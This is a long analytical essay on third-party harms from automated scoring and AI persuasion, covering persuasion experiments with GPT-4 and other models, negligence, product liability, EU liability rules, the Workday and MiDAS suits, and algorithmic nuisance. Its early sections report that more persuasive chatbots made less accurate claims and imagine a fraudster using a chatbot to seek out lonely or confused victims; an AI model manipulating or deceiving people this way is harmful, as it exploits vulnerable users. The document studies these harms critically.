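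In this model, the platform steers its own customer, so she isn't a third party in the same way as Epsilon's victims. But the platform learned her weaknesses from other people's data, and she would have gained nothing by guarding her own.

### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

These models are based on the assumption that data about people help to change their behavior. Researchers have tested part of this assumption by having AI systems debate volunteers, with and without information about them.

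*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each had a ten-minute written debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

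GPT-4 with personal information about participants was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent without it. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81.2 percent higher, with a wide plausible range of 26 to 161 percent. On the five-point scale, the difference was about a third of a point. When GPT-4 lacked the personal information, the increase was 21.9 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. Having the same information did not measurably help human debaters.

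The 81.2 percent figure compares an AI with a human, so it overstates the effect of the personal information. The ratio of the two results suggests that the information raised GPT-4's odds of persuading people by about 49 percent. This comparison included about 300 people and was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04, with the usual threshold at 0.05).

A much larger set of experiments found a much smaller benefit from personal information. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. After conversations averaging nine minutes, people who had talked to a model with no personal information about them were 8.5 points closer to its side on a 100-point scale than people who had no such conversation. Giving the model personal information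 added 0.43 points, or about 5 percent of that effect.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They put people's initial opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on personalized conversations, and trained a second model to choose the reply that would best persuade a particular person. None of these added more than one point. Telling a model to give people facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

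The two studies are not directly comparable. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue, and people who have just defended a position may respond differently from people who are only chatting. The kinds of personal information also differed. Still, the larger study is better evidence of the average effect, partly because small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects.

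Work from 2026 has not settled whether personalized messages are more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones only in the second study. Messages personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a company with bad data may be better off using generic messages. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the British result as another case in which personalization did not work, but points out that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT now store memories about their users. A chatbot with months of memories has far more information about a user than the six facts that GPT-4 received.

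People may also like or trust a system more without changing their behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot used to request charitable donations. Trust and empathy changed, but donations did not change consistently. Similarly, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred a model trained on their own preferences. Asking people whether they find a chatbot convincing could therefore be a poor way to measure its influence on what they do.

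### Choosing the message or choosing the victim

Personal data can help a manipulator choose whom to target, even if the message isn't tailored to each person. Epsilon's clients sent out mass-produced letters and used the data to choose the recipients. The British experiments tested whether a model persuades people better by tailoring its arguments to them, so they don't show whether data are useful for choosing targets.

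An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that personal information moved everyone by 0.43 points, or that it moved one person in 50 by 21.5 points and nobody else at all. A political campaign that has to reach millions of voters would gain little either way, but in the second case a fraudster who could identify the susceptible people would gain a lot.

Researchers disagree about how much people differ in their susceptibility to manipulation. Salvi and colleagues note that targeting works only if different groups respond differently to the same message, which some researchers doubt. *Sensed but Not Told* mentions a recent experiment with deceptive AI arguments in which the effect depended on people's existing opinions and knowledge of the topic. The 12,000 people who repeatedly paid one of Epsilon's clients are stronger evidence that some people are far more susceptible than others, at least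 to scam letters. But none of these experiments tested whether a system could identify the most persuadable people in advance and influence only them, which would be closer to what Epsilon did.

AI could also make it cheaper to find such people. A fraudster with a chatbot could start conversations with a million strangers, drop the ones who ask sensible questions, and concentrate on those who seem lonely or confused. The fraudster wouldn't need a data broker, because the victims would reveal their weaknesses as they talked.

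### People affected by someone else's choice

Manipulation can also hurt people whom nobody tried to influence. The adult children of elderly victims testified at the trial of Epsilon's managers, and relatives may have to support a parent who has given away her savings. Manipulating an election could hurt many more people. If an operator sways enough voters, as in Zittrain's example of Facebook, everyone has to live under the resulting government, including people who never saw a message.

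A small effect would be enough to change the result of a close election. Suppose a million people vote and one candidate would win by 505,000 votes to 495,000. If an operator gets 5,001 of that candidate's supporters, about half a percent of all voters, to switch, the other candidate wins.

But votes are much harder to change than this arithmetic suggests. People were paid to take part in the British experiments, whereas most voters can end the conversation whenever they like. The experiments measured opinions on particular issues, and someone can change her mind about one issue without changing her vote. The effect also faded, and in the first experiment 36 to 42 percent of the change produced by conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, but an operator would still have to reach people repeatedly or shortly before the election.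 Rival campaigns can use the same tools, which may cancel out much of the effect.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses psychographic profiling, which sorts voters by personality, as one of its main cases. The practice became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. There is no good evidence that the firm's profiling changed the result of an election. Such evidence would be hard to get, because ballots are secret and nobody can rerun an election without the firm's messages.

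It is also hard to say what the other voters have lost. People who vote for the losing side have to accept a choice that others made, and a candidate who wins votes with good arguments does not wrong the people who voted the other way. They have a stronger complaint if the winning side deceived people, because the result then reflects voters' wishes less accurately. If the most persuasive chatbots are also the least accurate, as the British finding suggests, an operator who wants only to win has a reason to spread false claims, and the people who believe those claims will vote on other issues too.

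## Can injured third parties sue in negligence or product liability?

Tort law makes people pay for some of the harm they do to others, including strangers. It is the obvious route to compensation for someone who loses a flat because of a vendor's mistake, and she can put a figure on her loss. A voter who dislikes an election result, however, cannot sue the company that swayed her neighbors. Defamation is one tort, but the most general is negligence, which covers harm that someone causes by not taking reasonable care.

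Suppose a vendor's software adds another woman's eviction to the file of Nora, a rental applicant. Her score comes out at 410, and the landlord rejects her because he requires at least 500. She rents a similar flat for $200 more a month, which costs her an extra $2,400 over a year, and she spends another $600 on application fees and storage. To recover the $3,000 in negligence, she has to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates this kind of loss.

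The Fair Credit Reporting Act may block an injured third party's negligence claim, because it restricts negligence claims over consumer reports in the same way as defamation claims. If vendors such as Eightfold are right that their scores are not consumer reports, neither the Act's protection nor its duties apply to them, and negligence becomes one of the few claims left.

### Does the vendor owe her a duty?

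Nineteenth-century courts generally let only the customer sue over a badly made or badly maintained product. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English mail coach broke down and injured its driver. The driver could not sue the man responsible for repairing it because that man's contract was with the Postmaster General. American courts made exceptions for inherently dangerous products such as poison.

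*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) made the exception the general rule. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care if its product will endanger "life and limb" when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

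Much of this applies to Nora's case. The vendor knows that its scores affect applicants, who are not its customers, and that landlords are unlikely to check them. Balkin wants courts to do as Cardozo did and base the duty on whom a company can foreseeably hurt, rather than on whom it has a contract with. One difference is that a bad score mostly costs Nora money, while a bad wheel can kill someone.

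Drug-testing cases may be a closer precedent. In *Landon v. Kroll Laboratory Specialists* (2013), a man on probation in New York sued a laboratory that had reported cannabis in his saliva. The laboratory's contract was with the county, but the state's highest court held that the laboratory could also owe him a duty, because a false result could change his life and the laboratory was in the best position to prevent one. The Texas Supreme Court took a narrower view in *SmithKline Beecham v. Doe* (1995), where a woman lost a job offer over a positive test that she blamed on poppy seed muffins. It held that the laboratory had no duty to warn her about poppy seeds.

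Like a drug test, a tenant score concerns one known person and can seriously harm her. A court that follows *Landon* could well find a duty to Nora, though losing a flat is less serious than going to jail.

### Was anyone careless?

Even if the vendor or landlord owed Nora a duty of care, she has to identify something they should have done differently. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that AI makes this much harder. Software that advises doctors is useful because it finds patterns they could not find themselves, and for the same reason they often can't tell when its advice is wrong. Negligence law holds people responsible only for harm they could have prevented by taking more care. If nobody could have spotted the error, the injured patient may get no compensation.

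Suppose doctors working alone injure 100 patients a year, 40 of them through carelessness. Doctors using the software injure 60, none through carelessness. Forty fewer patients get hurt, but the number who can recover compensation falls from 40 to zero.

Selbst describes three further complications. People have limited attention and skill when they work with machines, hackers can attack decisions that didn't previously involve software, and biased tools can spread injuries unevenly. Courts usually learn what counts as reasonable care as a technology becomes familiar, but he doubts this will happen quickly with AI, because companies keep it secret and it changes fast. He thinks negligence law will probably need to be supplemented with rules that require AI to be transparent and interpretable.

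His main examples come from medicine, finance, data security and driving. He lists employment and lending among the uses that tort law does not regulate, so Nora probably starts in a weaker position than the patient.

Yet a vendor may be able to predict how many errors it will make even if it can't predict which reports will contain them. A vendor that sells 100,000 reports a year may know that about 500 of them lead to wrongful rejections because it matches names loosely. American courts sometimes use a test from Judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If checking full dates of birth costs 50 cents a report, the vendor would spend $50,000 to prevent $1.5 million in losses, or $3,000 for each of the 500 people. Stricter matching might also miss 50 real evictions that cost landlords $4,000 each. Including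 those losses raises the cost of the precaution to $250,000, which is still far less than $1.5 million, so omitting it still looks careless.

A year before Selbst's article, Pasquale's *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* (2019) proposed attaching duties to the data that companies use. A company that relied on faulty data would owe compensation to the people harmed as a result, and punitive damages if its reliance was repeated or willful. Judges could draw some of their standards from existing regulations on collecting and using certain kinds of data, such as health records.

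Pasquale calls data faulty if they are inaccurate or inappropriate. Nora's file is inaccurate, and she can prove it with the court record of the eviction, without understanding the model. Inappropriate data can be true but misleading. If poorer patients do worse after transplants because they have trouble getting follow-up care, software may learn to recommend against giving them transplants. A tenant score could be misleading in a similar way if it counted every eviction case a landlord files, including those the tenant wins.

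This approach only partly answers Selbst, because the two largely address different faults. It would help Nora, but not an applicant whom the model misjudges despite accurate and suitable data.

### Would she have got the flat?

Causation is simple if the landlord rejects everyone who scores below 500 and would otherwise have offered Nora the flat. Usually there are other applicants. If Nora and three others met his conditions and he would have chosen among them at random, she had a 25 percent chance of getting it. Courts normally ask whether the mistake more likely than not caused the loss, so her claim would fail.

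Suppose a vendor's mistakes exclude 1,000 applicants who each had a 25 percent chance of getting a flat. About 250 of them lose a flat because of the mistakes, but none can prove they were among the 250. Many US states let patients claim for a lost chance of survival. A similar rule here would pay each of the 1,000 applicants a quarter of the loss, and the total would be the same as compensating 250 people in full. Courts have been much more reluctant to apply such a rule outside medicine.

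The vendor can also argue that the landlord made the decision. That argument is strong if the landlord weighed the score against references and an interview, but weak if the vendor designed the score to be used with a cutoff. Courts often hold both parties responsible when one makes a mistake and the other reacts to it exactly as the first expected.

### The economic loss rule

Nora's most serious problem is that she has lost only money. Under the economic loss rule, people generally can't recover in negligence for financial loss unless it follows from an injury to them or damage to their property. For example, a careless truck driver who wrecks a bridge has to pay the bridge's owner, but not the shops across the river that lose customers while it is closed.

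One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread widely. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued accountants who had carelessly approved a bankrupt company's accounts. Cardozo, who had widened the manufacturer's duty in *MacPherson*, refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for carelessness. He warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

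Another reason is that people can often protect themselves by contract. A shop that rents space by the bridge could negotiate a lower rent for any month when the bridge is closed.

Neither reason applies well to Nora. The vendor knew whom its report was about, and she had no contract with it through which to ask for protection. A third reason is harder to answer. The extra $2,400 that Nora pays is another landlord's gain, as with Mary Louis's higher rent, so making the vendor pay the whole $3,000 might charge it more than society lost. Her fees and the time she spent searching are still real losses.

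Some courts make exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a building's owner hired a contractor who was slow to finish work on the building, which a restaurant rented. The California Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor for lost profits, partly because the work was meant to affect the restaurant and the harm was foreseeable. Nora could make the same argument, since a tenant score is meant to affect the tenant. Another exception covers people who rely on careless professional information, but the landlord relied on the score, not Nora.

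Suing for emotional distress instead is unlikely to work, because most American courts allow such claims in negligence only if the person was also physically hurt, was in physical danger, or falls into a narrow special category.

### Is a score a product?

Under strict product liability, an injured person only has to prove that a product had a defect and that the defect hurt her, not that anyone was careless. This would avoid much of the problem Selbst raises, although he objects that it could let professionals escape their own duties by "buying a fancier computer".

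New Jersey judges use a score called the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to release before trial. June Rodgers blamed the score for the death of her son, because a state court had released the man accused of murdering him days earlier. She sued the foundation behind the score under the state's product liability law, and lost. The Third Circuit's *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) held that the score was not a product because the foundation did not distribute it commercially, which she had not contested, and because a formula is neither a physical object nor anything like one. The judges also saw a free speech problem in applying strict liability to information and recommendations.

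The first reason would not protect a vendor that sells scores to landlords. The decision is not binding precedent and left open whether the score caused the death. The trial judge had doubted that it did. According to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), he held that the score "merely informs a judge's decision".

Later rulings have weakened the second reason somewhat. *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (Henson, 2026) describes a 2023 federal ruling that compared some features of social media platforms to physical products. In 2025, another federal judge let Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies proceed. Her 14-year-old son had become attached to the company's chatbot before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as her claims concerned its design, but not the ideas it expressed.

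Courts have not all ruled the same way. Families of people killed in a mass shooting argued that YouTube and Reddit had designed their recommendation software defectively. A New York trial court let the case proceed in 2024, but an appeals court dismissed it in 2025. The majority relied on Section 230 and free speech, and worried that a different ruling would expose platforms to very broad liability.

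The distinction between design and ideas doesn't clearly help Nora. She could call loose name matching a design fault, but the information it produced is what harmed her, so her case is closer to *Rodgers* than to Garcia's. Even if a court called the score a product, the economic loss rule applies in product liability too. The later rulings matter more to people who suffer physical or psychological injuries.

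### Europe's new rules leave the same gap

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person can sue the manufacturer without having a contract with it or proving that it was careless.

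The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, as long as the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

But the Directive compensates only certain kinds of damage, as these examples show. They assume that a defect in the software caused the harm.

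| What happens | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A tenant pays more rent after a wrongful rejection | No, because she has lost only money |
| A job applicant suffers discrimination | No |
| A shopper suffers embarrassment after a false match | No |
| The same shopper develops a medically recognized anxiety disorder | Yes |
| A faulty update destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, as loss of personal data |
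| An app leaks the photographs but does not damage them | No, because it has only invaded her privacy |

Most harms from automated decisions therefore fall outside the Directive. A damaged reputation, an unexplained refusal and a manipulative offer can all do serious harm without making anyone ill. The Directive leaves people free to claim for them under other laws, such as the GDPR.

The European Commission proposed a second measure in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved a breach of certain duties, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

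The withdrawn proposal would have helped some people more than others, because it left each country to decide which losses to compensate. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness. Germany's main negligence provision protects health, property and similar rights, but generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. If Nora lived in Germany, the proposal might have made it easier for her to prove what went wrong, but she might still have received no compensation.

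### What happened when people sued the vendors

The best-known American cases against vendors have relied on the Constitution or on discrimination statutes, which avoid the economic loss rule. Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued companies that had worked on MiDAS, the software behind Michigan's false fraud findings. They argued that companies working so closely with a state must also respect due process. According to the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, this due process claim was the only one still in the case.

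No jury ever decided the case. Four plaintiffs settled for $180,000, an average of $45,000 each before any legal fees, as InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports. Lawyers for the vendors FAST and CSG said their clients would have won at trial, and FAST's added that the plaintiffs had conceded FAST was not responsible for the harm. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) puts the price of MiDAS at $52 million. The settlement was about a third of 1 percent of that, which gave future vendors little reason to question an agency's instructions.

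Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, has got further with a discrimination claim. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software. He says every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

US employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, but they also cover an employer's "agent". In a suit against Workday, Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it work they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants (Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024)). A company that sells a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the disparate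 impact claims continue.

An agent normally acts under someone else's control. This makes it harder to treat a software vendor as an employer's agent when the employer can't see how the software works. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the employer keeps enough control if it can switch features off, overrule a result or end the contract. A client controls a lawyer in much the same way without being able to check the legal reasoning. When software only makes recommendations, Chang would still treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow them, even though the recruiters have the formal right to decide.

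California adopted a similar definition of an agent in its 2025 employment regulations. Chang overstates the evidence for the theory by counting the agreement between Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong support. The regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling, and Mobley's lawyers were certain to adopt a theory that had already worked for them.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Workday also failed to remove the claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

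The case may still shrink. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective, but on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data did not include it. Workday also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

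The last argument proves less than it seems to. People join such a case because employers turned them down, so their accounts would probably sound alike whether or not the software discriminated. The accounts therefore can't show whether it did. The missing age data are a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, because a disparate impact claim depends on comparing groups. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

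Mary Louis's case against SafeRent similarly relied on housing law. The Fair Housing Act forbids making housing unavailable because of race, and it applies to more than landlords. The settlement set no precedent, but its limits on showing the score may protect later applicants more than the money does.

None of these cases would help Nora, because the vendor's mix-up of her file had nothing to do with her race or age, and the vendor was not working for the state.

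### What liability insurance changes

The company that loses such a case may not be the one that pays. Pasquale mentions contracts for health record software that protect the vendor from liability even for errors its customers have repeatedly reported. Chang notes that Workday negotiates with its customers over who will cover legal claims, and regards this as the normal way to divide the risk. An applicant who did not sign such a contract can still sue, but its terms affect which company gains from fixing the software. A vendor whose customers cover its losses has less reason to improve its matching, even though it may be the only company able to do so.

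Insurance can also weaken the incentive, or strengthen it. Suppose a vendor has a 10 percent chance each year of losing a $10 million lawsuit. Testing its software properly would cost $300,000 a year and halve that chance, reducing expected damages by $500,000 a year. The table shows what four vendors would save by testing, leaving aside reputation and legal fees.

| Vendor | Yearly saving from testing | Worth $300,000? |
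|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with $20 million in assets | $500,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $2 million in assets | $100,000 | No |
| Fully insured, premium the same either way | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, premium based on its risk | $500,000 | Yes |

A small uninsured vendor with $2 million can't lose more than that, so it ignores most of the harm it might do. If the law required it to carry $10 million of insurance and the insurer priced the risk accurately, it would have the same reason to test its software as a large vendor. But insurers have difficulty pricing the risk accurately when there have been few lawsuits and the software keeps changing.

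Henson argues that insurers usually develop new policies when courts create new kinds of liability, and expects them to do so for algorithms. Ordinary business policies now often cover only accidents that cause bodily injury or property damage. They may not pay for depression without physical symptoms, or for harm caused by a deliberate design choice. Policies for professional errors and for hacking also have gaps.

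Insurance also affects whom people sue. Henson cites research showing that plaintiffs prefer defendants with insurance and try to frame their claims to fit the policy, so courts hear more claims framed that way. Demand for the insurance depends on a credible threat of being sued. As long as the economic loss rule protects Nora's vendor from negligence claims like hers, the vendor has little reason to insure against them, and no insurer will ask how it matches names.

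## Should the law treat these harms like pollution?

Suppose Nora's vendor takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It will still make some mistakes, and under negligence law it owes nothing for them. A factory can likewise run its furnaces as carefully as any competitor and still cover the neighbors' washing in soot. But the neighbors may be able to sue for nuisance, and proof that the factory took care does not necessarily defeat their claim.

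A private nuisance interferes with someone's use and enjoyment of her land without anyone entering it, as when the smell of a pig farm keeps a family indoors. It usually affects a fairly small group of people, who can sue for themselves. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right everybody shares, such as the right to use a road or fish in a river. Public officials normally bring the case, and a private person can sue only if she suffers a different kind of harm from everyone else, as a fisherman does when a mill poisons the river and he loses his living. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop, or to pay for putting things right, which lawyers call abatement.

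Balkin had both kinds in mind when he proposed algorithmic nuisance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Software has no intentions, so nobody can base liability on what it meant to do.
2. The harm is a matter of degree.
3. The harm builds up as many operators judge the same people.
4. Operators who take care can still make too many decisions.
5. The people harmed cannot avoid the decisions or bargain with the companies that make them.
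6. Operators should therefore bear the costs that they now shift onto others.

If a clerk turns applicants away out of spite, a court can hold the clerk's employer responsible for that spite. The first premise rules out the same kind of claim about software, because software has no spite. Balkin would instead ask whether the effects of using the software are reasonable from the point of view of society as a whole. This doesn't excuse an operator who knowingly picks a biased model, since ordinary discrimination law already covers that.

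For the third premise, Balkin compares a person's digital identity to a stream into which companies keep adding new scores and labels. One company's judgment is like "just a little bit of pollutant in a river that everyone else uses". The damage comes from the combined judgments of many companies, especially when they reuse each other's scores.

Balkin says that he is offering an analogy and that algorithmic harms are not nuisances in the traditional common-law sense. Even if a court rejected a nuisance claim from Nora, a legislature could accept his argument and write rules modeled on environmental law.

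### Too many careful decisions

The fourth premise matters most, because if care were enough to prevent excessive harm, negligence law could suffice. The economist Steven Shavell explained the problem in a 1980 article, "Strict Liability versus Negligence". The harm drivers do depends on both how carefully they drive and how many miles they drive (their activity level). A court can find out whether a driver was speeding, but it can't easily judge whether her trip was worth making. Under negligence law, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents she causes, so she has no financial reason to consider them when she decides whether to drive. Under strict liability, she would pay for them all, so she would make only the trips that were worth their full cost.

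Suppose a company can run up to 10,000 background checks a year. The first is worth $10 to the company, and the value falls steadily to zero by the last. Each check does an average of $4 of harm to other people, even though the company takes due care.

| | 10,000 checks | 6,000 checks | 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's gain | $50,000 | $42,000 | $18,000 |
| Harm to others | $40,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
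| Net gain to society | $10,000 | $18,000 | $10,000 |

A negligence rule permits all 10,000 checks, and the company runs them all because it gains something from each. The best number for society is 6,000, where the company's gain from one more check equals the $4 of harm it does to others. The last 4,000 checks bring the company $8,000 but cost other people $16,000, a net loss to society of $8,000. If the company had to pay $4 for each check, it would choose to stop at 6,000.

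The third column shows what happens if the charge is mistakenly set at $8. The company stops at 2,000 checks, and society is no better off than with no charge.

Software increases the risk that companies will make too many decisions about people. If each check took $5 of a clerk's time, the company would stop at 5,000. Without that cost, it would run 10,000, each as careful as before. Balkin argues more generally that algorithms lower the cost of judging people, so companies do it more often and more widely.

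The example shows that careful operators can make too many decisions, but not that they are doing so now. If each check did 10 cents of harm, the best number of checks would be 9,900 and the excess would cost society only $5. Nobody appears to have measured the real harm per check for tenant scores or hiring software.

### Is a reputation like a river?

Private nuisance protects land, and Nora's complaint isn't about land. Public nuisance is broader and can cover public health, safety and morals, but it still requires a right that the public holds in common. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, distinguishes these common rights from rights that each person holds individually, including the right not to be defamed or defrauded. Nora's claim to an accurate file looks like one of these individual rights. Even if one vendor is responsible for a thousand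 false eviction records, each record is a separate private wrong.

The comparison with pollution fits better when no single decision explains the harm. A suitable applicant rejected by one employer can normally hope that another will judge her differently. Her chance of that depends on the combined choices of all the employers, and it falls if they buy systems that tend to make the same errors.

A wrongful rejection, unlike smoke damage, usually benefits another person, who gets the flat instead. A charge should therefore cover only what is wasted, such as Nora's application fees, her weeks of searching and any loss from tenants ending up in flats that suit them less well.

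### Measuring one company's share

If harm builds up across many operators, it is hard to say how much each one caused. Courts have occasionally assigned liability without an exact answer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women injured by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This was workable because the pills were essentially the same. It would be much harder to divide responsibility among the operators behind a credit score, a false criminal record and a bad result in a hiring game.

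Even when operators use identical software, their individual shares of the harm may not sum to the total. In the earlier example, five employers share a model that wrongly rejects the same 1,000 suitable people. If any one employer switched to a separate screen that wrongly rejected half of all suitable applicants at random, about 500 of the 1,000 would get through. Each employer could therefore save about 500 people from being rejected everywhere, and the five figures add up to 2,500, although only 1,000 people were rejected everywhere. Charging each employer for 500 people gives it the right incentive to switch, but the total collected is two and a half times the harm. Reducing the charge to 200 people each corrects the total but leaves each employer with too little incentive to switch.

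A tax or a fine can tolerate this mismatch better than a lawsuit can, because it doesn't have to match what particular victims lost.

### What if the charge stops useful decisions?

Some decisions benefit outsiders, as when a background check keeps out a tenant who would have flooded the building. If each check in the earlier example also benefited other people by $1, the right charge would be $3 and the best number of checks would be 7,000. If the outside benefit were more than $4, the company would be running too few checks, and there would be a case for a subsidy. The law scholar Keith Hylton, whose account of activity levels Balkin cites, would impose nuisance liability only when the costs to outsiders are far greater than either the benefits to them or the ordinary background level of such costs.

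The effect of a charge also depends on what operators would do to avoid it. If the law charged for mistakes made by software but not for those made by a hurried recruiter, an employer might go back to the recruiter. That would increase the harm if the software did $4 of harm per applicant and the recruiter did $7. The charge should probably apply to the harm whether software or a person made the decision, although a recruiter's snap judgment is less likely to affect an applicant's next interview.

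### Coase and the two sides of a harm

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected to treating one side as the cause of a harm and the other as its victim. One of his examples was a London confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor after the doctor built a consulting room next to it. The noise harmed the doctor, but stopping the machines would have harmed the confectioner. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

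Suppose using the machines is worth $300 to the confectioner and moving the consulting room would cost the doctor $200. If the two can bargain at no cost, the room moves under either legal rule, and the rule determines only who bears the cost. The doctor pays for the move if the law favors the confectioner, but if it favors the doctor, the confectioner pays him between $200 and $300 to go.

Coase's argument suggests that the people being scored may sometimes be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than the vendor can. If Nora could catch a mistake in her file with $20 worth of her time, and the vendor would have to spend $50, making the vendor do all the checking would be wasteful. Shavell raised a similar problem with strict liability, under which victims who expect full compensation have little reason to limit their exposure.

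Balkin accepts that both sides contribute to a conflict, and considers whether people should have incentives to expose themselves less to algorithmic judgment. He answers that people need work and housing, and that they shed data just by living in a digital world. Bargaining is no more realistic, because people would have to find out which companies hold their data and then organize thousands of others in the same position.

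This reply is largely consistent with Coase, who stressed that bargaining is often too expensive and that the legal rule then affects what people do. But it doesn't justify compensating everyone in full. If a vendor sends an applicant her file and asks her to confirm it, and she ignores an obvious error, it seems fair to reduce her damages. It isn't reasonable to reduce them because she failed to check a file that nobody told her about.

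### How far have courts stretched public nuisance?

American states and cities have brought public nuisance suits against makers of guns, tobacco and lead paint, and against power companies over carbon dioxide, with mixed results. In 2019, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's opioid crisis. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. The judges found that the company had not interfered with a right the public shared and did not control the pills after selling them, and they feared liability without any clear limit.

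An Ohio case ended similarly, but for different reasons. Two counties had won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart over opioid sales. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of products.

A claim against a company that scores people might avoid some of these objections. A vendor that calculates each score on its own computers has more control over it than a drug company has over pills it has already sold. If a score is not a product, as the court held in *Rodgers*, the Ohio ruling might not apply. But the Oklahoma court's requirement of a shared public right would still be a serious obstacle for someone in Nora's position.

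A public nuisance claim fared better in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that in March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The nuisance claim went to a judge, who on 6 August ordered Meta to fund a $567 million abatement program, according to *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026). The money is for treating and preventing mental health problems among young people. Associated Press' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge likened the platforms to factories.

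That comparison is close to Balkin's, and the ruling shows that a court can treat a software company's effects on a population as a public nuisance. It is weaker support for claims about scores, because many of the children were Meta's own users and because public nuisance traditionally covers public health but not mixed-up tenant files. The ruling also came from a trial judge, so it does not bind courts in other states.

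The size of the payment also affects activity levels. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the two awards at $942 million in total, or about 1.6 percent of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. But New Mexico has well under 1 percent of the US population, and similar awards in every state would take a far larger share of the company's profit.

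### Data as the pollutant

*Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018) applies the comparison to collecting and releasing personal data, rather than to decisions, as Balkin does. One of its examples is Strava, an app that published a map of its users' exercise routes. Clusters of activity in remote places revealed the locations of secret US military sites, which harmed national security more than any one runner's privacy.

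Ben-Shahar uses this idea to explain why people say in surveys that they worry about data collection but hand over their own data for very little. If they mainly fear what large databases do to society, their behavior is consistent with their worry, because one person's refusal would make little difference. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. People may not understand what companies can infer, or may realize that their friends have already revealed most of it.

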